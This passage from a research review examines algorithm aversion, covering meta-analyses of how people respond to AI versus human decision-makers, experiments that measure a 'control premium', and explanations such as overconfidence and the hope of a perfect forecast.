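People unsurprisingly prefer AI where they think it does better. But in the top-right cell, they prefer humans even though they see AI as more capable in general. They may believe that a system which is good on average will miss what is unusual about them, as Paul Meehl's statistical model would miss the broken leg, so this preference may also rest on a belief about performance. However, this cell contains only 27 effects, and the framework does not fit every study. Even in the top-left cell, the researchers estimate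 that the middle 80% of true effects run from −0.14 to 0.67, so some studies there should find a preference for humans.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, analysed 440 effect sizes from 76,142 people and found a small average preference for humans (*d* = −0.21). The effects varied so much between studies that about a third of true effects should favour AI, so the average is a poor predictor of how people will respond in any given situation.

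This average combines judgments of how competent an AI seems, feelings about it and intentions to use it. The AI may be a forecasting formula, a voice assistant or a robot. Several features of the studies make the average a poor measure of algorithm aversion in the strict sense of choosing a less accurate human.

- **The AI's performance.** Only 35 of the 440 effects come from comparisons in which the AI performed better than the human. Their average was −0.11, which is not statistically different from zero. For 275 effects, there was no information about relative performance.
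- **The human.** In 81% of cases, the AI's rival was an expert, and the average was −0.27. Against non-experts, it was 0.01. People seem to compare AI with the particular human on offer, much as Logg and colleagues' participants did.
- **What people did.** Only 67 effects (15%) measured actual behaviour, and only 52 (12%) came from studies in which choices had real consequences for participants.
- **Who had the last word.** The average was −0.28 for AI with extensive autonomy and −0.05 for AI with limited autonomy. This fits the finding that people accept algorithms more readily when they keep some control, but the two sets of studies differed in other ways, and people may also think an AI makes fewer serious mistakes when it has less freedom.

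The shortage of behavioural evidence is a serious problem because it is unclear whether people's actions are more or less favourable to AI than their opinions. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in attitudes than in behaviour. In the data of Zehnle and colleagues, the average for behaviour was slightly less negative than for everything else (−0.14 against −0.23), though the difference could be due to chance. The two meta-analyses also disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation for robots than for intangible algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that robots got the most negative responses. However, only 13 of the effects in Zehnle and colleagues' data involved robots, and the two teams selected and coded studies differently.

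The kind of decision seems to matter more consistently. Zehnle and colleagues found an average of −0.45 in legal matters and public safety, compared with −0.12 in business operations and management. This may help explain why a survey about serious risks found that large majorities preferred humans, while an experiment about small investments did not. But high stakes can't be the whole explanation, because the difference between high-stakes and low-stakes tasks in general was small and could be due to chance.

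### Have attitudes changed?

AI systems have become far more capable and far more widely used since Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to bet on a linear model. If aversion comes mainly from doubts about how well algorithms perform, it should have declined, and the results of Zehnle and colleagues suggest that it has.

| Year of publication | All responses | Judgments, such as competence | Feelings | Behaviour and related responses |
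|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–14 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | – |
| 2015–19 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 onwards | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

The first two rows together rest on only 43 effects, so the main evidence is the change after 2019. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also describes a "small, decreasing reluctance" to accept AI, based on 287 effect sizes from 136 studies. The meta-analyses draw on overlapping literature, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had pooled separate studies.

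In the most recent studies, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans but still responded to it slightly less favourably in their feelings and behaviour. If the same people held both views, something other than doubts about its ability must have put them off. But different studies measured different responses, so the gap could also come from the tasks researchers chose. The trend over time could also reflect differences between studies, because nobody asked comparable people the same questions every few years. Newer studies may have tested better systems, more familiar tasks or more realistic situations, and Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was smaller in more realistic studies.

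The data on this trend also stop early. The newest articles in the Zehnle meta-analysis date from 2023, and those in the Qin meta-analysis from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Neither meta-analysis can show much about how people respond to the AI assistants they now use every day.

A newer experiment suggests that too much faith in algorithms can be as much of a problem as too little. After finding that people overpaid for an algorithm's stock-price forecasts, Hanaki and colleagues ran a second experiment in which buyers could revise their bids repeatedly after detailed feedback on how good the advice was and whether it had been worth the money. Buyers kept overpaying, particularly for the algorithm's forecasts, perhaps partly because they could always ignore the advice. In the 2015 studies, by contrast, seeing a model's results put people off using it even when it outperformed them.

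Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or under, from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received an identification from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

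In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public. They count these rejections as algorithm aversion and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to take good advice.

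These are percentages of trials, not people, and they are harder to interpret than they look. Kahn and colleagues describe looking at advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the number of trials is too large for that. The public took part in five easier rounds each, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved an AI, so

expected trials with AI advice = 702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560

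and the published figure is 1,592. The percentages therefore seem to cover every easier trial with AI advice, including those in which the AI was wrong and those in which it agreed with the participant. The advice was correct in about half of them, so 45% of all trials means that people left their answers unchanged in about nine out of ten trials with correct advice. Many of them had presumably been right already and had nothing to change.

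Despite the matching percentages, the cadets may have been much better than the public at recognizing good advice as well as bad. In practice rounds without a time limit, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were equally accurate, correct advice contradicted the cadets in about 23% of cases and the public in about 48%. Since both groups changed roughly a tenth of their answers, the cadets would have rejected about half of the correct advice that contradicted them, and the public about four-fifths. These are very rough estimates, because time pressure probably made the first answers worse.

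The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, but the cadets also had military training and knew more about AI, so the comparison is weak evidence of change over time. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public agreed. Neither group changed its answers significantly more or less often for an AI than for a human analyst, so a dislike of algorithms is unlikely to be the main reason they rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish distrust of the system from participants' confidence in their own first answers.

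## Will people give up money or accuracy to keep the decision themselves?

To learn whether people knowingly give up money or accuracy to keep a decision, researchers have to know what those people believe about their own accuracy and the algorithm's. They also have to find out whether people mind handing the decision to anyone, or only to a machine.

### What a refusal can show

Suppose a person can make a forecast herself or let an algorithm make it, and a correct forecast earns a prize of B dollars. She thinks her own chance of being right is q_H and the algorithm's is q_A. Let v be the intrinsic value she places on control, and m how much she dislikes having an algorithm decide, both in dollars. She keeps the decision when

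q_H × B + v > q_A × B − m

which is the same as

v + m > (q_A − q_H) × B

The right-hand side is what she expects to lose by refusing the algorithm. An experimenter who knows her beliefs can calculate this loss, then change the payment for using the algorithm until she switches. This measures the sum v + m, but not v or m separately. Someone who loves making decisions and has no feelings about machines can switch at the same payment as someone who would happily let another person decide but can't bear to let a machine do it.

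Say the prize is $20, and she thinks she has a 50% chance of being right and the algorithm has a 60% chance. Refusing the algorithm costs her $2 on average. She still refuses until the experimenter offers her an extra $1, whatever the result, for letting the algorithm decide. Refusing would then cost her $3 on average, so v + m is $3. That $3 could come from the value she places on control, her dislike of algorithms, or both.

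Now the experimenter offers her a human agent, who she thinks also has a 60% chance of being right. This time she demands an extra $2, so she is giving up $4 to keep the decision rather than let a person make it. If she has no feelings for or against the human agent, the whole $4 is the value of control. In that case m must be −$1, meaning she slightly likes having an algorithm decide.

She may well have feelings about the human agent, though. If h is how much she dislikes having another person decide, the two offers show that v + m is $3 and v + h is $4. From the difference, the experimenter can conclude that she minds the algorithm $1 less than the person, but not how much she values control. She could place no value on it and dislike the algorithm by $3 and the person by $4.

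The estimate will also be off if the experimenter misjudges her beliefs. Suppose the algorithm is right 70% of the time, and he wrongly assumes that she knows this. He will calculate that refusing costs her $4 and put v + m at $5 instead of $3. With a $20 prize, each percentage point of error about her beliefs shifts his estimate by 20 cents.

Economists use the term *control premium* for what a person gives up to keep a decision, after accounting for her beliefs about accuracy. In practice, it also includes any other benefits of keeping the decision, such as the fun of forecasting, minus the effort of making it.

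### Putting a price on ceding control

With the menu of choices that Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf used in 2024, researchers can find the payment at which a person cedes control to the algorithm. A person with the beliefs in the example who cared only about expected earnings would cede control even at a cost of nearly $2. The woman in the example cedes it only when she gains $1. The $3 difference between their switching points is her v + m. A single yes-or-no question would not have distinguished her from someone who would cede control only for $10.

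Information about the algorithm's performance made participants more willing to give up control, so some of their reluctance must have come from not knowing how good the algorithm was. In the model, the information raised q_A, though it may also have lowered m if people dislike algorithms partly for being unfamiliar.

The menu offered only one kind of agent, so it can't show whether participants' remaining reluctance after they got the information came from valuing control, disliking algorithms or not being convinced by the figures. Carelessness could also contribute. If nearly everyone would earn more by giving up control, people who choose at random will mostly err by keeping it, which looks like underuse.

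### Offering an AI agent and a human agent

In *Delegating in the Age of AI*, Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025) ran two laboratory experiments in which participants' decisions affected their pay. Each participant stated her willingness to delegate to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. One experiment was about hiring, which depends on judging people, and the other was about forecasting, which is more analytical. The experiments also differed in how many decisions participants made.

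Participants delegated too little to both the AI and the human, even when they knew that both performed better. But they were more willing to delegate to the AI. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that algorithm aversion may come less from distrust of AI than from a general preference for making one's own decisions.

This is the pattern in the $3 and $4 example, and it is hard to reconcile with a special dislike of machines. If that dislike were the main problem, people should have delegated more readily to the human, particularly in hiring, where many people would expect human judgment to matter. In Study S5 by Dietvorst and colleagues, people were also less willing to commit to another person's forecasts than to an algorithm's.

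The comparison between the two agents is more convincing than the conclusion about autonomy. Suppose a participant overrates her own chance of success by 10 percentage points. With a $20 prize, this makes each agent look $2 worse to her than it should. Since the same people judged both agents, her overconfidence cancels out when the researchers compare her answers about the AI and the human. It doesn't cancel out when they ask why she refused both:

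apparent value of control = true value of control + (amount by which she overrates herself × B)

Telling participants that an agent performs better reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A participant can accept that the agent beats most people and still think she is an exception. She may be right, since an agent that beats the average participant can lose to the best ones. A stronger check is to ask each participant to estimate her own chances of success and the agent's, and to reward her for answering honestly. Economists have done this in studies of control that didn't involve algorithms.

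Participants may also have expected the AI to be more accurate than the human, which would have given them a practical reason to prefer it. The comparison would then be a weaker measure of how they felt about either agent. Isolating those feelings requires participants to believe that the two agents are equally accurate, whatever their actual records.

### People do not resist every algorithm

People's reluctance to delegate to an algorithm depends a good deal on what the algorithm does, whereas a general preference for deciding should make them reluctant to delegate to any algorithm. *Trust in interactions with AI systems*, from the Swiss research institute TWI, summarizes an experiment in which people chose between lotteries or let an algorithm choose for them. Most were happy from the start to delegate to an algorithm that picked the lottery with the highest expected value.

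Noticeably fewer people delegated to a personalized algorithm than to a simple rule. The personalized algorithm used people's earlier choices to try to choose what they would have chosen themselves, while avoiding obviously bad options. This result is surprising if people refuse algorithms because they want decisions to reflect their own tastes. Perhaps they found a simple rule easier to trust than one that "relies on modern decision science", as the experimenters put it. People were also quicker to abandon the personalized algorithm after a lottery paid nothing, but dissatisfaction with its choices was not the main reason fewer people delegated to it.

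Nobody in this experiment had to pay to keep or give up control, so the results don't give a value for v. Delegating also saved people the trouble of choosing. Still, if most people would rather hand over a simple financial choice than make it, any intrinsic value they place on control must be smaller than what they expect to gain by letting the algorithm choose.

In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) present evidence from two experiments with 5,639 participants that contradicts earlier research suggesting that people prefer humans to make moral decisions.

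Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed experiments from 2020 to 2026, most of which gave participants a financial stake in their decisions. He concludes that the results fit neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general appreciation of them. People may underuse a helpful AI because they can't see how it works, distrust the institution behind it or want autonomy. They may also rely too much on a poor AI, or delegate decisions to avoid responsibility.

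Irlenbusch adds that some resistance to AI is principled and comes from a concern for human agency or dignity. In the model, this concern can belong to either v or m. A patient who insists on deciding about her own treatment values control, so she wouldn't be satisfied with a doctor's decision any more than an algorithm's. A patient who refuses the algorithm because she thinks a human should decide, whether or not it is her, objects to the machine and would be satisfied with a doctor's decision.

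### Choosing between control and better results

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, varied the type of agent separately from the user's control over it. They described human and algorithmic agents that left the user either some control or none.

Their first three experiments involved 1,192 British residents, roughly 400 in each. Two were about investing and one was about dating. Participants each read one of eight versions of a story and imagined that it was happening to them. The versions differed in whether a human expert or an algorithm made a decision for the participant, whether the predicted benefit was high or low, and whether the participant had control over the decision. Participants then rated how acceptable they found the decision and the expert or algorithm that made it.

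The results gave little evidence that people prefer human decision-makers by default. Participants cared about how much good the decision was expected to do and whether they could control it. The human expert could also take control away from them, so this is a fairer test of the dislike of algorithms than asking people to choose between an algorithm and themselves.

These participants each judged a single agent, so they never had to give up benefits to get more control. In the three 2025 experiments, Schaap and colleagues had 841 people compare human and algorithmic agents that offered different mixes of control and benefits. One choice might be between an algorithm with better predicted results and a human who gave the participant more say. There was again only limited evidence of aversion to algorithms as such. Control and benefits both affected people's choices, but people weighed them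 differently in finance and in romance.

That makes it unlikely that people would give up the same amount of money or accuracy to keep control of every decision. But these experiments can't show how much they would actually give up, because it is easy to turn down a better return when the investment is imaginary. The choices in the earlier studies were hypothetical, and the later studies used a conjoint design, a survey method in which people choose between described options.

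Control in these stories also has instrumental value. Someone who can reject an unpromising date will probably have a better evening than someone who has to go, and she may know things about her own taste that no agent does. She can therefore reasonably want control over a matchmaker's decision even if she places no value on deciding for its own sake.

### Control premiums without algorithms

Economists have measured what people pay for control in experiments without any algorithm, so a dislike of machines can't inflate the result.

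**Betting on oneself.** In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014), participants chose whether their pay would depend on their own quiz answer being correct or on a partner's. Based on their own stated beliefs, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves in 56.4% of the choices, but they did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets to make their pay depend on themselves.

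The main advance in the study by Owens and colleagues, described in a 2012 working paper, was measuring participants' beliefs. Each participant saw ten questions from her own quiz and ten from her partner's, for 15 seconds each, and estimated the chance that each would be answered correctly. She did this before she knew that she would be choosing between bets. Later she saw her estimates again, say 50% for herself and 55% for her partner, and chose whose answer would earn her $20 if correct. If she chose her own, she knowingly gave up $1 on average, by those estimates.

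Participants also had a financial reason to give honest estimates. The computer could pick one of a participant's estimates and compare it with a random percentage. If her estimate was higher, a correct answer to that question won her $20. Otherwise she entered a lottery with the random percentage as her chance of winning $20. Someone who thought she had a 50% chance but said 70% could therefore miss out on a lottery with a 60% chance.

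Owens and colleagues point out that, with this method, a participant who would rather depend on her own answer than on a lottery has a reason to overstate her chances. Part of her wish for control would then look like confidence, and the measured premium would be too small.

Participants answered their own quiz questions whichever bet they chose, so enjoyment of the quiz cannot explain the premium. Uncertainty about the partner doesn't seem to explain much of it either. Some participants learned the partner's own estimate, his score on an earlier quiz and how many people had got the question right, and there was little evidence that this reduced the premium. But participants paid to have their earnings depend on their own performance, which is not quite the same as paying to make a decision themselves.

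Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) had participants either choose a project that affected both themselves and an agent, or delegate the choice to the agent. They compared how much people valued a gamble that came with control and one with the same odds and payoffs that did not, so the measure doesn't rely on stated beliefs. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) reports a premium for control of 18% to 26% in the two relevant decisions where the participant and the agent had no conflict of interest. The premium also depended on how much was at stake.

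**Choosing between equally good options.** Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2026), in *Choosing (not) to choose*, removed the instrumental value of control by finding two lotteries that a participant liked equally. One lottery paid 600 points with a 25% chance and 1,600 points with a 75% chance. The other paid 600 points or a larger prize with equal chances, and the researchers adjusted the larger prize over ten choices until the participant had no preference. They then measured how much she would pay to choose between the lotteries herself instead of letting another participant choose.

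Someone who cares only about results should pay nothing, since she is equally happy with either lottery. The 1,422 online participants were willing to pay 67 points on average. The expected value of the first lottery was

25% × 600 + 75% × 1,600 = 1,350 points

so the premium was 5.0%. It was slightly higher, at 5.6%, among the participants whose choices were the most consistent. When people kept the choice and had to make it, they split almost evenly between the lotteries, which is what one would expect if they really had no preference.

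Participants varied widely. Of them, 53.8% would pay to choose, 27.1% would pay *not* to, and 19.1% would pay nothing either way. The median was 12 points, less than 1% of the expected value, so a minority with a strong wish to choose accounts for much of the average. The stakes online were tiny, as 67 points came to less than seven pence. In a laboratory version with higher stakes, 123 Swiss students would pay 43 points on average, about 22 centimes, and the median was zero.

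Freundt and colleagues also ran a version in which the alternative to choosing was a coin toss. The average premium fell to 33 points, about 2.4% of the expected value. Among the participants with the most consistent choices, it was 15 points, which is not statistically different from zero.

If people pay twice as much to keep a choice from a person as from a coin, they are probably paying partly to avoid depending on another person (h in the model). A human agent is then a poor neutral standard for experiments with AI agents. People in Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf's experiments may have delegated more to the AI than to a human because they minded a human deciding for them. Less of their reluctance to delegate would then come from valuing control itself.

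This reading is uncertain because the researchers ran the coin version more than a year after the main experiment, with only 195 people, so the groups may have differed. Also, someone who leaves a choice to a coin may feel that she has chosen to gamble, in which case she hasn't given up control.

In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) reached a different conclusion about motives. They ran experiments in France and Japan to try to separate the desires for independence from other people, power and self-reliance. People in both countries placed a significant value on control, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. This supports the autonomy explanation better than the coin experiment does, because a self-reliant person should resist an AI agent as well as a human one.

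In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice of Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz (2025) found an intrinsic preference for choosing in general-population samples from nine countries, but its strength differed starkly between countries. Within countries, the preference was stronger among people who placed more value on self-reliance and personal identity.

### A premium with nobody to distrust

In Korting's own experiment, no other person could take over the decision. She was studying contracts that let an electricity company switch off customers' air conditioners when power is short. In her laboratory version, participants earned $1 for each word they found in a grid. They had 30 seconds but could pay for 60. Under some contracts, they faced a known chance of losing the option to buy more time.

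Korting asked participants what flat fee for the extra time they would accept instead of taking that chance. For someone who is neutral about both risk and control,

fair flat fee = (chance of keeping the option × low price) + (chance of losing it × most she would pay for extra time)

Suppose the low price is 50 cents, she would pay up to $2 for the extra time, and she has a 20% chance of losing the option. The fair flat fee is 80% of 50 cents plus 20% of $2, or 80 cents. If she would accept a fee of 96 cents, her premium is 20%. Korting's participants paid 9% to 32% above the instrumental value on average, and about three-quarters of them paid a positive premium. In money, the premium grew almost in proportion to both the stakes and the chance of losing control.

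People often give small chances too much weight, so they might overpay to avoid a small risk of losing the option. Korting tested this with contracts that had a chance of a high price instead of a chance of losing the option, and concluded that this tendency could not explain the premium.

But the reasons participants gave were consistent with their having overestimated what the option was worth. If they did, at least part of this premium was instrumental, meaning that they wanted to keep the option because they expected to benefit from it. Researchers can therefore remove distrust, conflicts of interest and other people from an experiment and still mistake an overestimate for a love of control.

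| Experiment | What people paid to avoid | Average premium |
|---|---|---|
| Owens and colleagues | Pay that depends on a partner's answer | 8–15% |
| Bartling, Fehr and Herz | An agent choosing the project | 18–26% |
| Korting | A chance of losing the option to buy time | 9–32% |
| Freundt and colleagues | Another participant choosing the lottery | 5.0% |
| Freundt and colleagues | A coin toss choosing the lottery | 2.4% |

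The smallest premiums come from the experiment that did the most to remove the practical benefits of choosing. Freundt and colleagues think their figure is lower than Owens's and Bartling's because they isolated a single motive more precisely. That is plausible, but people may also find it dull to control a choice between two equally good lotteries. Someone who would pay little for that control might pay much more to choose her own students or investments.

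### Are these premiums large enough?

If a person is right half the time and would sacrifice 10% of her expected earnings to keep a decision, an algorithm has to be right more than 55% of the time before she will use it:

accuracy needed = own accuracy × (1 + control premium)

Someone who is right half the time and puts a 5% premium on deciding for themselves would use an algorithm only if it were right at least 52.5% of the time. With a 32% premium, it would have to be right at least 66% of the time. In the share-price experiment by Filiz and colleagues, the algorithm was right 70% of the time, and guessing was right about half the time. A student who believed both figures would have refused the algorithm only if their premium were above 40%. Yet 72% of the students refused it in the first round, and they still made about half of their decisions without it at the end.

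A few people do value control very highly. In the study by Freundt and colleagues, 30 of the 1,422 participants, about 2%, accepted every price they were offered for choosing. A far larger proportion of the students refused the algorithm. Unless forecasting share prices makes people want control far more than these other tasks do, most of the students must have had another reason, such as thinking that their guesses were better than chance.

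A modest premium for keeping the decision could change more people's choices when the algorithm's lead is small or people are unsure of it. In the first of the 2015 studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants would have earned an average of $1.38 from their own forecasts and $1.78 from the model's. A premium of 5% to 15% of their own earnings would be 7 to 21 cents. Someone with that premium would still choose the model if they knew that refusing it cost 40 cents, but might well refuse if they thought it cost only 10 cents.

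The appeal of adjusting a forecast by 2 percentiles is harder to explain by a wish for control. In that experiment, a forecast that missed by the announced amount earned 20 cents, so premiums of 5% to 32% would be worth between 1 and 6 cents. The right to adjust could raise a participant's bonus by about 4 cents at most, so the wish for control might matter as much as the hope of better forecasts. However, people pay those premiums to keep a whole decision or to avoid losing an option. For a wish for control to explain the choices, people would have to value the right to adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles almost as much as deciding alone.

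## What else could explain refusing a better algorithm?

A premium of 5% or 10% for keeping a decision can't explain why so many people refuse an algorithm they know is much better. Many of them must have other reasons. Some may hold mistaken beliefs, such as an inflated view of their own skill, which accurate feedback ought to correct. Others may have tastes that feedback wouldn't change. For example, someone who cares only about being exactly right may prefer an erratic forecaster to a steady one even when she knows how accurate both are.

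### Overconfidence

In Study 2 of their 2015 paper, Dietvorst and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three payment rules. One group would earn a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth, and another for each forecast within 20. The third group's pay depended on their average error.

People with the easy 20-percentile target were less likely to choose the model than people paid by average error (p = .003), and probably less likely than people with the 5-percentile target (p = .059). They were about as confident in the model as the other two groups, but more confident in their own forecasts, at 3.20 out of 5 compared with 2.67. Dietvorst and colleagues connect this with earlier findings that people have more relative confidence in themselves when a task is easy.

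The easier target also raised the model's success rate. If errors follow a bell curve, the averages in Study 2 imply that about 52% of the model's forecasts were within 20 percentiles of the truth, compared with about 42% of the participants' own. Refusing the model would then have cost about a dollar over ten forecasts, compared with 68 cents under the 5-percentile rule. So the easier target seems to have made people more likely to refuse the model while making refusal more expensive.

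This is good evidence that confidence affects the choice, although participants rated their confidence only after choosing. Confidence can't fully explain the choice, because people in Study 4 also became less willing to use the model even when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied overconfidence in people who always made the final decision. They gave 249 online participants multiple-choice questions that required logical reasoning about a short passage. Participants answered, saw an AI system's answer and could then change their own. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. The AI answered four of every six questions correctly (67%), while participants averaged 57% even with its help.

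| Estimate of own score | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 50% | 72% |
| Accurate | 53% | 61% |
| Too high | 32% | 45% |

People could use this AI and still make the final decision, so a wish to keep the right to decide is an unlikely reason for ignoring it. Overconfidence is more plausible, but He and colleagues measured it by comparing people's estimates with their final scores, which partly depend on whether they accepted good advice. Suppose two people each start with three right answers and estimate that they will finish with four. One accepts good advice on another question and finishes with four, while the other rejects it and finishes with three. Only the second counts as overconfident, although both made the same estimate.

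He and colleagues also tried to correct how people judged their own performance. About half of the participants took a four-question tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. Those who had misjudged their first score were off by 1.67 questions on average before the tutorial and 1.14 after it. But the overconfident ones switched to the AI's answer in 31% of disagreements before the tutorial and 36% after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

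Among people who had underestimated themselves, accuracy fell from 73% to 55% after the tutorial. Some of this drop would probably have happened anyway, because people who do unusually well on six questions tend to do less well on the next six. Overall, accuracy and reliance on the AI did not differ significantly between participants who had the tutorial and those who hadn't. Making people more realistic about themselves doesn't seem to be enough to make them use good advice.

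### Hoping to be exactly right

A person may know that an algorithm has a smaller average error than a human and still prefer the human, because she doesn't care much about average error. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, propose that people have "diminishing sensitivity" to error, meaning that the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 matters more to them than the difference between being off by 10 and off by 12.

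Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are always off by 10, while a person's are perfect half the time and off by 24 the other half. The person's average error is 12, so the algorithm is more accurate. But if what bothers someone about a forecast is the square root of its error,

penalty for the algorithm = √10 ≈ 3.2

average penalty for the person = ½ × √0 + ½ × √24 ≈ 2.4

and she should choose the person. This is a taste for risk, since she accepts some terrible forecasts in exchange for some perfect ones.

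If this idea is right, people should also refuse algorithms more often when outcomes are less certain. When an outcome is easy to predict, a good algorithm is nearly always close, so there is little to gain by gambling on a human. When the outcome is very uncertain, even the best possible algorithm is seldom exactly right. Across nine studies with 4,820 participants, Dietvorst and Bharti found that people were less likely to use the best possible algorithm when outcomes were less predictable. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, this held even when participants recognized that the algorithm did better on average. They thought their own forecasts were more likely to be perfect.

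Other experiments by Dietvorst and Bharti let participants choose only between models. Participants would pay more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to other models with the same average performance and expected earnings. A model made the forecasts in every case, so neither a wish for control nor a dislike of machines can explain this preference.

Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, found the same preference in 16 further studies. In one, participants had to forecast how many of a flower's five petals would have spots, after learning about the 35 flowers that had already bloomed. The average number of spotted petals was 3.2, the median was 4 and the most common number was 5. Given a choice of three models that forecast these numbers, 61% of participants chose the one that forecast 5. Only 13% chose the one that forecast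 3.2, which would have the smallest average *squared* error, a standard that statisticians often use to build models.

The 2015 studies give less support to the idea that people refuse an algorithm because they hope for a perfect answer. In both airline experiments, participants who could choose between the model and themselves rated the model's chance of a nearly perfect forecast, but only those in Study 3b also rated their own. All four groups in Study 3b gave the model the better chance. Those who had seen both perform expected the model to rank about 16 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves about 9.

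Dietvorst and colleagues then looked only at the 795 people in Study 3b who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Of those who hadn't seen it perform, 63% bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. So roughly four in ten refused it anyway. They gave these estimates after choosing, when anyone who wanted to justify betting on themselves would have been tempted to rate their own chances above the model's.

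The airline rankings were fairly predictable, though. The model's forecasts had a correlation of .92 with the results, compared with .53 for the business-school applicants. The hope of a perfect answer should matter more in the harder task, predicting how the applicants would do. In Study 1, which used that task, people who had seen only the model's results thought that 28% of its forecasts and 33% of their own would fall within 5 percentiles of the truth. People who had seen both the model's results and their own expected 37% for the model and 32% for themselves. The hope of a nearly perfect answer could therefore explain some refusals in the first group, but the second group also refused the model, even though they expected it to be nearly perfect more often than they would be.

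The wish to be exactly right also doesn't explain the appeal of small adjustments well. If the mathematics-score model's errors followed a bell curve, about 7% of its forecasts were within 2 percentiles of the truth and about 35% were within 10. Someone who wanted to be exactly right should have found an allowance of 10 percentiles far more attractive than one of 2. But Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were insensitive to the size of the allowed adjustment.

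Dietvorst suggests that people also treat human judgment as the default and ask whether an algorithm meets some target, when they should ask whether it beats the human. Another article from Chicago Booth describes participants who had learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal, and who stuck with human forecasting even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Their own forecasts would presumably have missed the goal more often, so it was a poor reason to refuse the algorithm.

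### What an algorithm might miss about a particular case

Paul Meehl's example of the broken leg gives people a sensible reason to distrust a formula, because a formula can miss an unusual fact that changes the prediction. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, found that many patients see themselves as such exceptions. People were less willing to use medical care from an AI than from a human, mainly because they worried that the AI would neglect their unique characteristics and circumstances. The reluctance was stronger in people who thought of themselves as more unusual. It disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalized, or when participants were choosing for someone else.

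A wish for control doesn't easily explain these results, since the patient hands over the decision either way. A general dislike of machines doesn't fit well either, because a person who felt it would presumably object on other people's behalf too. But a patient who worries about being an exception may doubt that the algorithm's average accuracy applies to her, which is different from refusing an algorithm known to be better.

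In ratings that Dietvorst and colleagues collected in 2015, this belief depended on the task. On a scale where 3 meant that the human and the model were equally good, participants rated the human better at treating each student individually, with averages of 3.60 and 3.48 in two studies. For US states, in the airline task, the averages were 2.94 and 2.89, slightly in the model's favour. Many participants still refused the model in that task, so they must have had some other motive.

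Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, found that people trusted and relied on algorithms less for tasks that seemed subjective. Describing a task as more objective made them more willing to use an algorithm for it. Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, point out that this evidence is limited because the algorithm was not recognizably the most reliable option and participants' pay did not depend on performance.

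In their own experiment, which did have these features, Filiz and colleagues found no sign that the need for human skills mattered. Students chose the algorithm 61% of the time, whether or not the service called for skills such as empathy. With only 143 students, the experiment could have missed a true difference of up to about 16 percentage points.

In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) distinguishes aversion based on beliefs about ability from simply disliking choosing algorithms. In her preregistered experiment, participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions and received varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. However, judging an answer is easier than trusting its source in advance, because the reader can see whether the answer makes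 sense.

### Responsibility, blame and credit

A decision-maker may expect people to blame her more for an algorithm's mistake than for a human expert's. She could be right, since Dietvorst and colleagues cite earlier research in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. A doctor may therefore avoid a diagnostic program to protect her reputation, even if she doesn't doubt its accuracy.

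If fear of blame matters, people should be more reluctant to use an algorithm when mistakes are serious. Filiz and colleagues' experiment, first described in *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, fits this prediction. Each of 143 German students played a business owner who had to choose either an algorithm or human experts to carry out one service. The algorithm would succeed 70% of the time and the experts 60%. A success earned the student €4, so choosing the experts cost 40 cents on average.

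To make these odds believable, the researchers had students pass a test of understanding and let them see the pack of cards that would decide their result, with seven winning cards out of ten for the algorithm and six for the experts. Only the story changed from one group to another. The students first rated how serious its consequences were, from 0 to 10.

| Service | Average seriousness | Chose the algorithm |
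|---|---|---|
| Reading MRI scans | 9.4 | 54% |
| Driving | 8.9 | 52% |
| Assessing criminal case files | 8.7 | 45% |
| Choosing recipes | 7.9 | 61% |
| Matchmaking | 6.3 | 75% |
| Forecasting the weather | 5.5 | 76% |

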